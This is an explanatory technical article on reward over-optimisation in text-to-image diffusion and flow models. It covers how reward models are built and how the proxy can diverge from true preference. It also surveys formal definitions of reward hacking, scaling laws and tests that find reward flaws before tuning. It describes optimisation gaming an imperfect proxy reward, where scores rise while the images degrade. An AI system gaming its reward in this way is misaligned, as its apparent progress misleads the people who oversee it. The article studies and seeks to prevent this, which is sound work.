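# Reward over-optimisation in image generators: how reward quality affects whether preference gains generalise

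## How a reward model is used to tune an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Its makers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images from the internet. This base model learns to imitate the collection, so its pictures are not always what people want. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, list wrong object counts and colours, blur, visible artefacts and unwanted content as common complaints. A second, much shorter stage of training, called tuning, aims to make the generator produce pictures that people would choose. Asking a person about every image used in tuning would cost far too much, so a second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and an image and returns a score meant to predict human preference.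 Tuning raises this score, called the proxy reward, which can differ from the true preference, or what the people concerned would actually choose. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where true preference stops rising.

Most of the generators in this literature make images by removing noise. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to real images step by step until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process with the caption as a guide. To generate an image, the network is applied repeatedly to fresh noise until the image is clean; Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a common test model, takes 40 steps by default. Flow models use a different formulation of the same process. Their training data are straight-line mixtures of an image and noise, x_t = (1 − t) × image + t × noise, and the network learns a velocity, the direction in which a mixture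 should move at each moment t. Generation follows that velocity from pure noise at t = 1 to an image at t = 0. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so a generator defines a probability distribution over images for each prompt, and tuning changes that distribution.

### From choices to scores

The raw material for a reward model is usually a pair of images made from the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. The model gives each image a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard tool for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

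P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Suppose image a scores 1.5 and image b scores 0.5. The gap is one point and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a person picks a is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of two points would make it 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked a and 1.31 if the person picked b.

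The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every image's score for a given prompt changes no predictions. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other images for the same prompt.

### The rewards that recur

Researchers often use the same few reward models both to train image generators and to evaluate them. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) sort these models into those built on the encoders CLIP and BLIP, those built on large multimodal language models, and those that use external tools such as object detectors.

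CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that place a caption and a matching picture close together in the same vector space. PickScore and HPSv2 both fine-tune CLIP on human choices, so each score measures how closely the prompt's vector and the image's vector agree. They differ mainly in who made the choices. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) built a web application where people typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie (a tie sets the target probability at one half). The training set contained 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) hired 57 contractors, who made about 798,000 choices over some 434,000 images. The images came from several generators and a collection of ordinary photographs. Many of the prompts came from real users, but the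 team first used ChatGPT to remove style words, because around 15% of the originals named one fantasy illustrator, Greg Rutkowski.

The LAION aesthetic score is also based on CLIP. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) fitted a linear model to CLIP's image vectors to predict ratings from 1 to 10. The ratings covered 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs. More complex models had slightly lower error, but the makers found the linear model's rankings the most visually appealing. The model is trained on ratings of single images rather than comparisons between pairs. It also ignores the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so a picture of a sunset gets the same score whether the user asked for a sunset or a bicycle.

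ImageReward uses BLIP, an encoder that combines the text and image features before a small network turns them into a score. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a professional labelling company. The annotators first rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked between four and nine images per prompt. A ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 pairs, and the rankings for 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 comparisons for the Bradley–Terry loss.

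More recent rewards start from large vision-language models, which can already describe a picture and answer questions about it. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, added a small scoring network to one such model, Qwen2-VL, and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. Their images include nearly 58,000 high-quality photographs, which extend the quality range above that of earlier datasets. HPSv3 also represents each image's score as a bell curve instead of a single number, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over it, which reduces the effect of doubtful labels. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, used no scoring network. They fine-tuned a vision-language model, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 examples to write its judgement as text, either a mark for one image or a statement that one of two is better. The examples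 cover images and video, and include judgements of both generated pictures and answers to questions about pictures.

Each of these models estimates the average taste of a group of people, who often disagree. Two annotators chose the same image in 65% of comparisons in ImageReward's data and in 78% in HPSv2's test set. The models also use different scales, so a half-point gain on one is not comparable to a half-point gain on the other. When each model's developers used it to rank well-known generators, average scores ranged from roughly 23 to 28 on HPSv2 and from −1.24 to 0.26 on ImageReward.

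Rewards based on object detectors and text readers don't depend on taste. *GenEval* (2023) uses a detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. It can count the people in a picture but not their fingers. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns such checks into rewards with simple formulas. For counting, the reward is 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested, so three dogs instead of four earn 0.75. For lettering, a text reader transcribes the text in the picture, and the reward is 1 minus the number of single-character corrections needed divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of zero. One wrong letter in a ten-character sign lowers the reward by 0.1. These rewards are hard to dispute as measures of what they check, but they ignore nearly everything else about the picture. *A Survey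 of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares recent tuning methods for image generators in three standard columns, GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore, the first two of which are checks of this kind.

### What tuning aims at

With a reward in hand, the obvious instruction would be to produce the highest-scoring image possible. Hardly anyone wants that literally, since it would throw away the variety and general competence of the base model. The usual target is a compromise:

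p_tuned(image | prompt) ∝ p_base(image | prompt) × exp(λ × r(image, prompt))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each image's original probability by the exponential factor, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the tilted distribution, and the reward weight λ sets how strongly it favours high-scoring images. At λ = 0, it is the same as the base model's distribution. As λ grows, probability shifts from low-scoring images to high-scoring ones. In the limit, only the highest-scoring images that the base model could already produce remain.

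For example, suppose that for some prompt the base model produces a flat snapshot 90% of the time and a well-lit picture 10% of the time, and that the well-lit picture scores two points higher. Tuning with λ = 0.5 raises the well-lit picture's share to 23%, λ = 1 raises it to 45%, and λ = 3 raises it to 98%. If the reward comes from Bradley–Terry training, then at λ = 1 two images that were equally likely under the base model appear in the same ratio as the predicted odds that a person would choose one over the other. Any larger λ exaggerates the preferences that the reward model learned, including its errors. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ that suits one reward model is little guide to the right value for another.

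The same target has a second description, and it is the one that most training code follows. KL divergence measures how far the tuned generator's distribution of images has moved from the base model's. The tilted distribution is the one that maximises

average reward − (1/λ) × KL(tuned ‖ base)

This follows because the expression equals a constant minus 1/λ times the KL divergence between the tuned distribution and the tilted one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the expression is largest when they match. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues write the penalty's weight as β, which corresponds to 1/λ, so a heavier penalty means a smaller λ.

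In practice, tuning often only approximates this target. In *Adjoint Matching*, which fixes λ at 1 in the tilted distribution, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) observe that most earlier methods for diffusion models largely ignored the base model's term and maximised only the reward. The number of training steps then serves as a cruder substitute for λ. They also prove that adding the KL penalty is not enough to produce the tilted distribution, because the finished image usually still depends on the noise it started from. The result is guaranteed only if tuning uses a particular schedule of added noise.

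### Three ways to use the score

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the generator. It draws n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Kirstain and colleagues found that human raters preferred images selected using PickScore to the generator's ordinary output 71% of the time.

Backpropagation traces the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps to find how small changes to the generator's weights would raise the score, then adjusts the weights in that direction. It requires a differentiable reward, but it is fast. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used it to raise LAION aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method.

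Reinforcement learning needs only a numerical reward, so it also works with rules that have no gradient, such as a count of wrong letters. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a decision and make the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. Flow-GRPO extended the approach to flow models, and Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count over 200 papers in that line of work since mid-2025.

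All three reliably raise the score, but published results differ on whether the images improve. When *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) tuned two fast generators on PickScore, all five quality scores on a separate set of prompts rose for one generator and four of the five rose for the other, though one of the five was PickScore itself. Hong and colleagues tuned the generator Janus-Pro on a version of HPS and found that HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while PickScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise. Anyone tuning a generator, or judging one that somebody else has tuned, therefore needs to know whether people also find the images better when the score rises, and whether preference measures not used in training improve too.

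## Why a higher score can come with worse images

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on the lettering reward, with no KL penalty to keep it near the base model. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the pictures became noisy around the lettering and their backgrounds blurred. Five scores not used in training fell, including PickScore (from 22.40 to 21.82) and HPSv3 (from 9.70 to 8.11).

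Learned rewards can fail in the same way. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a run on the generator Qwen-Image in which the training reward kept rising while the images degenerated. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the artefacts that appear when engineers optimise PickScore or HPS. Both rewards are learned from human choices, yet they can give higher scores to changes that people dislike.

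### What counts as reward hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They wrote about policies, meaning rules by which an agent chooses actions, but a generator that draws images at random is a policy too. Write J(π, R) for the average of reward R over the images that generator π produces. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two generators π and π′ for which

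J(π, proxy) < J(π′, proxy) and J(π, true) > J(π′, true)

In other words, switching from one available generator to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house whose three rooms matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen alone can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives one point for a clean attic and none for a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together matter more. The lettering reward is much like the attic proxy, because it leaves out most of what people care about in a picture.

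Hardly any proxy meets this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the search covers all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because an average reward, as a sum of probabilities times rewards, is linear in the probabilities. Any two linear functions that differ by more than scale and a constant have some direction along which one rises and the other falls. If the search covers only a finite list of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this finite-policy theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts (for a generator, the image distributions) do not all lie on one line. The theorem does not guarantee that the proxy in use is unhackable.

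Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that a definition that counts nearly every reward as hackable is little help in choosing between rewards. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy already produces, but optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The correlation condition rules out trivial cases, such as maximising the negative of the true reward and calling the outcome hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this as the less strict definition.

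He and colleagues carry the second condition over to image generators. A proxy is hackable with respect to the base model if

J(π, true) < J(base, true) for some π that maximises J(π, proxy)

This test is usable, but it applies only at the point where the proxy reward can't be raised any further. It doesn't show how much optimisation is safe before that point, and a generator that improves and then loses half of the improvement still passes.

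### Where the labels run out

Training penalises a reward model's wrong score only when it leads to a wrong prediction about a labelled pair. The model also scores images unlike any of the labelled ones, but nobody has checked those scores. He and colleagues therefore describe learned rewards as accurate only within the distribution of their training data.

Unchecked scores are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Scores that are too low do limited damage, because the generator only misses out on some good images. Scores that are too high are dangerous because tuning makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring images, even when the scores are wrong. Harder optimisation therefore increases the share of images whose scores are overestimates.

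Suppose that for one prompt the base model produces three kinds of image: ordinary, better and flawed. People like the better images and strongly dislike the flawed ones, which are so rare that annotators hardly saw any. The proxy scores ordinary and better images correctly, but its score for flawed images is badly wrong. A repaired version of the proxy changes only that score.

| Kind of image | Base probability | Proxy reward | Repaired proxy | True value |
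|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | 0.001 | 3 | 0.5 | −2 |

The tilted distribution weights each flawed image by a factor of exp(λ × reward). Under the original proxy, this factor is about 20 at λ = 1 and about 8,100 at λ = 3.

| Reward weight λ | Share of flawed images | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | Mean true value with the repaired proxy |
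|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 19.8% | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 73.7% | 2.39 | −1.29 | 0.68 |

At λ = 1, tuning nearly doubles the true value. The true value peaks at about 0.20 near λ = 1.24, where over-optimisation begins, and drops below the base model's level at about λ = 1.8. The proxy reward rises throughout, and rises fastest while the true value is falling. Someone who watched only the proxy reward would conclude that the model was improving faster than before.

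Across the base model's images, the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.87, so the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require is present at the start. Across the tuned generator's images at λ = 3, it is −0.91. Tuning has changed only the mix of images, not the reward model.

The rarity of flawed images gives limited protection. They start 900 times rarer than ordinary images but score three points higher, so the two become equally common when 3λ equals the logarithm of 900, at about λ = 2.3. Making flawed images another thousand times rarer would only raise this λ to about 4.6.

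A proxy's average accuracy on ordinary samples can miss the error that matters most. Suppose a tester draws pairs of base-model images of different kinds and counts how often each proxy gives the higher score to the image with the higher true value. The original proxy is right 98.9% of the time and the repaired one 99.0%. They differ only on the flawed images, which make up one in a thousand base samples, so a check on 500 images would include none of them about 61% of the time. Yet the original proxy ruins the generator at λ = 3, while the repaired one multiplies its true value by seven.

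The repaired proxy still wrongly ranks flawed images above ordinary ones. It remains hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because moving some probability from ordinary images to flawed ones raises the proxy while lowering the true value. But by He and colleagues' definition it is safe, because its maximiser produces only better images. In practice, the two proxies differ in which images they rank at the very top. Mistakes lower in the ranking do some harm, but optimisation does not magnify them in the same way.

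Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training maximises a correlated proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. A stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. Their theory favours a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which squares the relative change in each outcome's probability and so rises sharply when rare outcomes become common. In the example, going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 raises the KL divergence from 0.10 to 1.20 and the χ² divergence from 0.44 to about 40. They tested the penalty on language models and simulated control tasks such as traffic, but not on image generators.

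The three numbers are invented, so they don't show how common or how overrated the flawed images are for PickScore or HPSv3. They also apply only if tuning reaches the tilted distribution, which still depends partly on the base model. A method that ignores the base model can produce images that the base model would almost never have produced, where labels are even scarcer.

A higher score can also come with worse images when the images are familiar to the reward model. A text reader can transcribe a sign correctly without assessing the scene behind it. If a change to the generator makes the letters slightly clearer and the background much worse, the lettering reward still increases. Reading the letters more accurately would not prevent this, because the reward does not measure the background, and this error is present from the first training step.

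*NormGuard* cites RSA-FT, a method based on the rival explanation that sharp reward landscapes cause over-optimisation. In such a landscape, a slight change to an image changes its score a lot, so RSA-FT trains the generator against a flattened version of the reward. This cause seems to me too narrow to replace the account above, but it fits within that account because a sharp peak is an overestimate very close to ordinary images, which a generator can reach with little change.

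### How far before the fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied when true preference might stop rising and start to fall for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold reward throughout.

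Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling it followed d(α − βd), with α and β fitted separately in each case. In both formulas α governs the early climb and β the later loss. Setting the slope of the first to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The whole gain has gone by the time d is about 2.7 times larger than that, or the KL divergence about 7.4 times larger. The best-of-n formula also passed a real advance test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

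They considered whether plain noise could explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Gold reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would not fall. Since the measured gold reward did fall, the proxies' errors must have had some other structure. Errors concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs, like the flawed images above, would explain the fall.

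Proxies trained on more comparisons lost less to over-optimisation, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger proxies also did better. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was about the same for every proxy size, so the improvement came from a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their mix of size and data. This suggests that ordinary test loss may be a fair guide to robustness within one family of models trained on one kind of data, although the three-image example shows that it need not be.

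*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the first formula to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It measures the outcome by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged a response better than the one in the dataset. The formula fit this win rate with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest KL divergence allowed, σ the spread of true reward among possible responses, and p the fraction of those responses that suit a given prompt. They prove that

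gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data hold no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields an average reward. At best, a policy can find the highest of 2pM rewards drawn from a bell curve, and the expected maximum grows like the square root of the logarithm of 2pM. Limiting the KL divergence from the base policy restricts the reward in a similar way, because a small divergence allows only mild selection from what that policy already produces. A policy whose KL divergence exceeds about log(pM) is therefore selecting more finely than the data can support.

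Under this rule, collecting many more comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain only modestly. Doubling the comparisons adds only 0.69 to the budget, and with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%. Taken at face value, the theorem would give HPSv3, with 1.17 million comparisons, a ceiling less than 3% above that of PickScore, which had half as many. But the theorem is based on the number of comparisons and assumes that nobody chose the pairs with their rewards in mind. It does not cover the effect of a dataset that includes better images, or of labels collected where the current reward is most likely to be wrong.

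Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and the test could not distinguish the two, though it favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fit was looser but the pattern held.

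The theory does not explain why over-optimisation can make true reward fall. To show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, the proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward then equals the average true reward, so harder optimisation leads to a plateau rather than a fall. This ideal proxy scores an unfamiliar response as average, but a trained network may give it a high score, such as 3. The theorem therefore locates the point where further optimisation stops helping, but whether true reward then levels off or collapses depends on how the trained network scores unfamiliar responses.

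Neither team tested its law on images. Aouad and colleagues also leave human preferences and policy training to future work; they only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written. Applying the laws to images would take some care because d is hard to measure. For a diffusion model, the KL divergence between distributions of finished images has no closed form, so Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues substitute an upper bound summed over the denoising steps (*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024).

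Image experiments show the general pattern. *PRDP* (2024) reports over-optimisation when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was tuned on the aesthetic score with no KL penalty or a weak one. With a penalty a hundred times heavier than the weak one, the aesthetic score still improved a good deal, and PickScore and HPSv2, which were not used in training, held up. These results are consistent with quality rising and then falling, but they cover too few settings to show whether the curve has the shape Gao and colleagues found or where an image generator's peak lies.

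### Is hacking inevitable?

Jena and colleagues go further and try to prove that reward hacking is inevitable without regularisation. If this is true in the ordinary sense of the words, improving the reward is futile.

Suppose training can produce any distribution over images for a prompt and maximises only the average reward. The average cannot exceed the highest score any image gets, and it equals that score only when all the probability is on images with the top score. The best distribution therefore produces the single highest-scoring image every time. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is equally good, but the team assumes that such ties are too few to preserve much variety.

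The argument holds even if the reward is correct. Jena and colleagues emphasise this in response to Clark and colleagues, who had blamed reward hacking on deficiencies in existing rewards. Clark and colleagues had also tried switching off random parts of the reward model during training. According to the proof, this failed because it amounts to training on a new reward, the average over the random choices, which has its own highest-scoring image.

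But the result's generality also limits it, because the proof applies even to a perfect reward. In that case, the generator always produces the image that people would most like to get for that prompt. Its average true reward is as high as it can be, so no hacking has occurred by He and colleagues' definition, and none could occur by Skalse and colleagues'. In the lemma, "hacking" means lost variety, which is a real defect but a different one. The repaired proxy in the three-image example shows the difference. As λ grows without limit, the generator produces only better images and the true value climbs to 1, but if there is only one better image, the user sees that same image every time.

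The argument also relies on strong assumptions. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which still includes every image the base model could produce. Training that stops early does not reach the optimum, and a real network cannot represent every distribution. But this limit on the network does not guarantee variety. Jena and colleagues tuned only a small set of added weights and still saw a severe loss of variety. After tuning on PickScore, Stable Diffusion XL drew an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn with much the same pose and background across noise samples.

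I still would not dismiss the lemma, since people usually ask for several images because they want a choice. A reward that scores one image at a time cannot measure variety across images, however well it predicts which of two someone would pick. If true preference includes variety, then every single-image reward is an incomplete proxy.

### Prompts with different ceilings

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, locate the trouble in the training target. Prompts differ in the highest reward that a decent image can earn. The team drew 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found clearly different ranges of scores. Common training methods nevertheless minimise one loss for all prompts, of the form

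loss = C − weighted sum of rewards

where C is a constant that stands for an upper bound on the reward. For some prompts C lies above anything that an acceptable image can reach. Training pushes on towards C regardless, the argument goes, and the only way to get there is through images that score too high and look bad.

C has no effect on training, even if the different ranges are plausible. Gradient methods respond to how the loss changes when the image changes, and a constant doesn't affect that. Minimising C minus the reward is therefore the same as maximising the reward, whether C is 1, 100 or set separately for each prompt. Training does push the reward to exceed the ceiling, but this is because it maximises the reward without limit, and the pressure would be just as great if every prompt had the same ceiling.

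A reward has no natural zero, so a developer could also shift each prompt's scores by a constant until all the ceilings matched. This would leave the tilted distribution unchanged, so the same images would gain probability as before.

The proof has another gap. Ba and colleagues define a hacked image as one that scores higher on some reward than every acceptable image for the prompt, but is of lower quality than the worst of them. Their proposition requires training to produce such images once it passes the highest score an acceptable image can get, but they assume the fall in quality rather than derive it. If the reward tracked quality perfectly, an image above that ceiling would be better than every acceptable one. The conclusion therefore depends on the reward overrating bad images, which is the same mechanism as in the three-image example.

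Evidence from tuning supports the same conclusion. The lettering reward has a maximum of 1 for every prompt, yet it still produced the noisy pictures in He and colleagues' run. That run also had no global target, because the algorithm compared each image's reward with the average for 24 images from the same prompt.

The team's own comparisons are the most direct test, and they show that prompt-specific ceilings alone account for little of the gain. The team measured how often an image beat the original generator's on four rewards at once. With a single global target, the rate was between 12.4% and 13.4% across four different weightings of the rewards. One version with prompt-specific ceilings reached 13.7%. Another penalised the squared distance between each reward and its ceiling for the prompt, which gives training a place to stop, but its rate was only 10.8%, and more of its images were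 worse on all four rewards (6.7%, against at most 3.7% with a global target). The full method reached 17.1%, and human raters preferred its images to those of both prompt-specific versions, but it also matches images to targets in a different way and drops rewards that show signs of collapse.

Part of the argument still holds, but it concerns the spread of scores more than their maximum. If one prompt's scores are twice as spread out as another's, the same λ pushes twice as hard on the first. In the three-image example, doubling all the proxy rewards at λ = 1 would lower the mean true value from 0.19 to −0.04. A setting that is safe for most prompts can therefore be too strong for some.

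The baseline algorithm used by He and colleagues divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. When all the images for a prompt score nearly the same, this turns tiny and often meaningless differences into large ones. When He and colleagues removed the division from the lettering run, the final HPSv3 score was 8.32 instead of 8.11, still well below the base model's 9.70.

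## Testing a reward before training on it

Scoring a few thousand finished images takes far less compute than a tuning run, so anyone choosing a reward can look for its errors before training. The obvious test is to count how often the reward matches human judgements of existing images, but this test is weak on its own. In the three-image example, the proxy that ruined the generator and the one that improved it differed by a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy on ordinary samples. The other checks target errors that optimisation is likely to exploit.

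### Ordinary images and the top of the ranking

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, TIA2, in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 50 images for each of 550 prompts. Three annotators labelled each of the 27,500 images good or bad, mainly by whether it matched the prompt, and each image took the majority label. Of the 550 prompts, 100 come from existing collections, 150 ask for between one and six of some object, and 300 ask for two different objects together.

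The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the mixed prompts, ImageReward reached 0.761 and PickScore 0.747. On the counting prompts, PickScore hardly changed, at 0.731, but ImageReward fell to 0.657. ImageReward's per-prompt AUROC, averaged over the 25 kinds of object, was 0.84 when the prompt asked for two objects and 0.52, little better than chance, when it asked for four. PickScore scored 0.87 and 0.73 on the same prompts, but dropped to 0.58 for five objects and 0.59 for six. A single average over mixed prompts would have hidden these drops, so the test prompts should resemble the prompts the generator will be given.

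AUROC also gives every mistake the same weight, wherever it falls in the ranking. Suppose 20 of a prompt's 50 images are good, and a reward ranks every good image above every bad one, except for one bad image that it puts first. Only 20 of the 600 good–bad pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.97. Yet anyone who keeps the highest-scoring image gets the bad one, and tuning would push the generator towards similar images.

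Kim and colleagues therefore also report average precision at k, which uses only the k highest-scoring images. It is usually calculated by finding, at each good image in the top k, the share of images up to that point that are good, then averaging those shares. If the good images in the top five are in places 1, 2 and 4, the result is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. If they are in places 3, 4 and 5, it is 0.48. The reward in the example above has a near-perfect AUROC, but its average precision at k = 5 is 0.68.

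AUROC and average precision can rank rewards differently. On the counting prompts, ImageReward had a higher AUROC than plain CLIP (0.657 against 0.595), but CLIP had the higher average precision at 5 (0.622 against 0.611). On the mixed prompts, ImageReward had a higher AUROC than PickScore but a lower average precision at 5 (0.755 against 0.779). These gaps are small, but where the two measures conflict I would use average precision, because optimisation favours the images that the reward ranks highest.

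TIA2 now serves mostly as a model for such tests, since its images come from an old generator. *RubricRM* (2026) uses more recent sets of human comparisons, including the text-to-image part of MMRB2 and GenAI-Bench, which has about 1,700 pairs. Accuracy on such sets is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found that HPSv3 picked the preferred image in 66.8% of ImageReward's test pairs, while two of ImageReward's annotators agreed only 65% of the time. A reward with that accuracy matches the labels about as well as a second annotator would, so this test can do little to distinguish between good rewards.

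### Flaws that optimisation tends to produce

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro on several rewards, alone and in combination, and saw the same kinds of artefacts every time: distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, a human body merged with a bear's head. They then tested the rewards directly on 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair share a prompt, but only one is free of such artefacts. A reward gets one point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the flawed image higher.

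| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

With 202 pairs, the accuracy of random guessing would vary by about 3.5 points either way, so HPS is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic score is worse than guessing, by a margin that chance would produce only about one time in fifty. HPS gave the flawed image the higher score in all four example pairs that Hong and colleagues publish. The gap was largest for a handbag to the left of a toaster, where the clean image scored 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290.

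Counting a tie as half a point makes UnifiedReward and ImageReward look similar, though they would behave differently in training. A tie doesn't push the generator in either direction, whereas a wrong ranking pushes it towards the flaw. ImageReward ranked the flawed image higher in 31% of pairs, and UnifiedReward in 12%. When UnifiedReward gave the two images different scores, it was right 78% of the time, against 68% for ImageReward. Its ties probably come from its output format because, as Su and colleagues note, it can give only whole-number marks when it rates one image at a time. Ties can still do harm, because if artefacts don't affect a reward's score but accompany something that raises it, training will not prevent them.

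A developer can build a similar set from an earlier run that went wrong by pairing the base model's images with images from an over-trained checkpoint and asking people to confirm which are flawed. Such a set covers only known flaws, and once a developer has adjusted a reward to pass it, a fair test needs new pairs. Hong and colleagues made this kind of adjustment with a small set of labelled images when they built a supplementary reward called ArtifactReward.

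### Whether the reward registers what is in the picture

People usually prefer the sharper and better-lit of two images, and a reward can predict many of their choices from that alone. Su and colleagues designed their test to remove this shortcut. Write the score of image x for caption c as

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

where a(x) is the image's average score over all captions and m(x, c) is the remainder, which depends on how well the image and caption match. If two images share a prompt, a reward can choose correctly just by having the right a. The team instead took one image and compared its scores for two captions, one correct and one wrong. The term a(x) is then the same in both scores and cancels, so only the match can decide the outcome.

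They turned eight existing tests of visual understanding into pairs of this kind, so a random guess is right half the time. Some of the wrong captions swap the attributes of two objects, while others reverse a spatial relation or give the wrong number.

| Reward | Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | Average of eight visual tests | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
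| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 77.2% | 74.9% | 59.5% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 85.9% | 62.7% |

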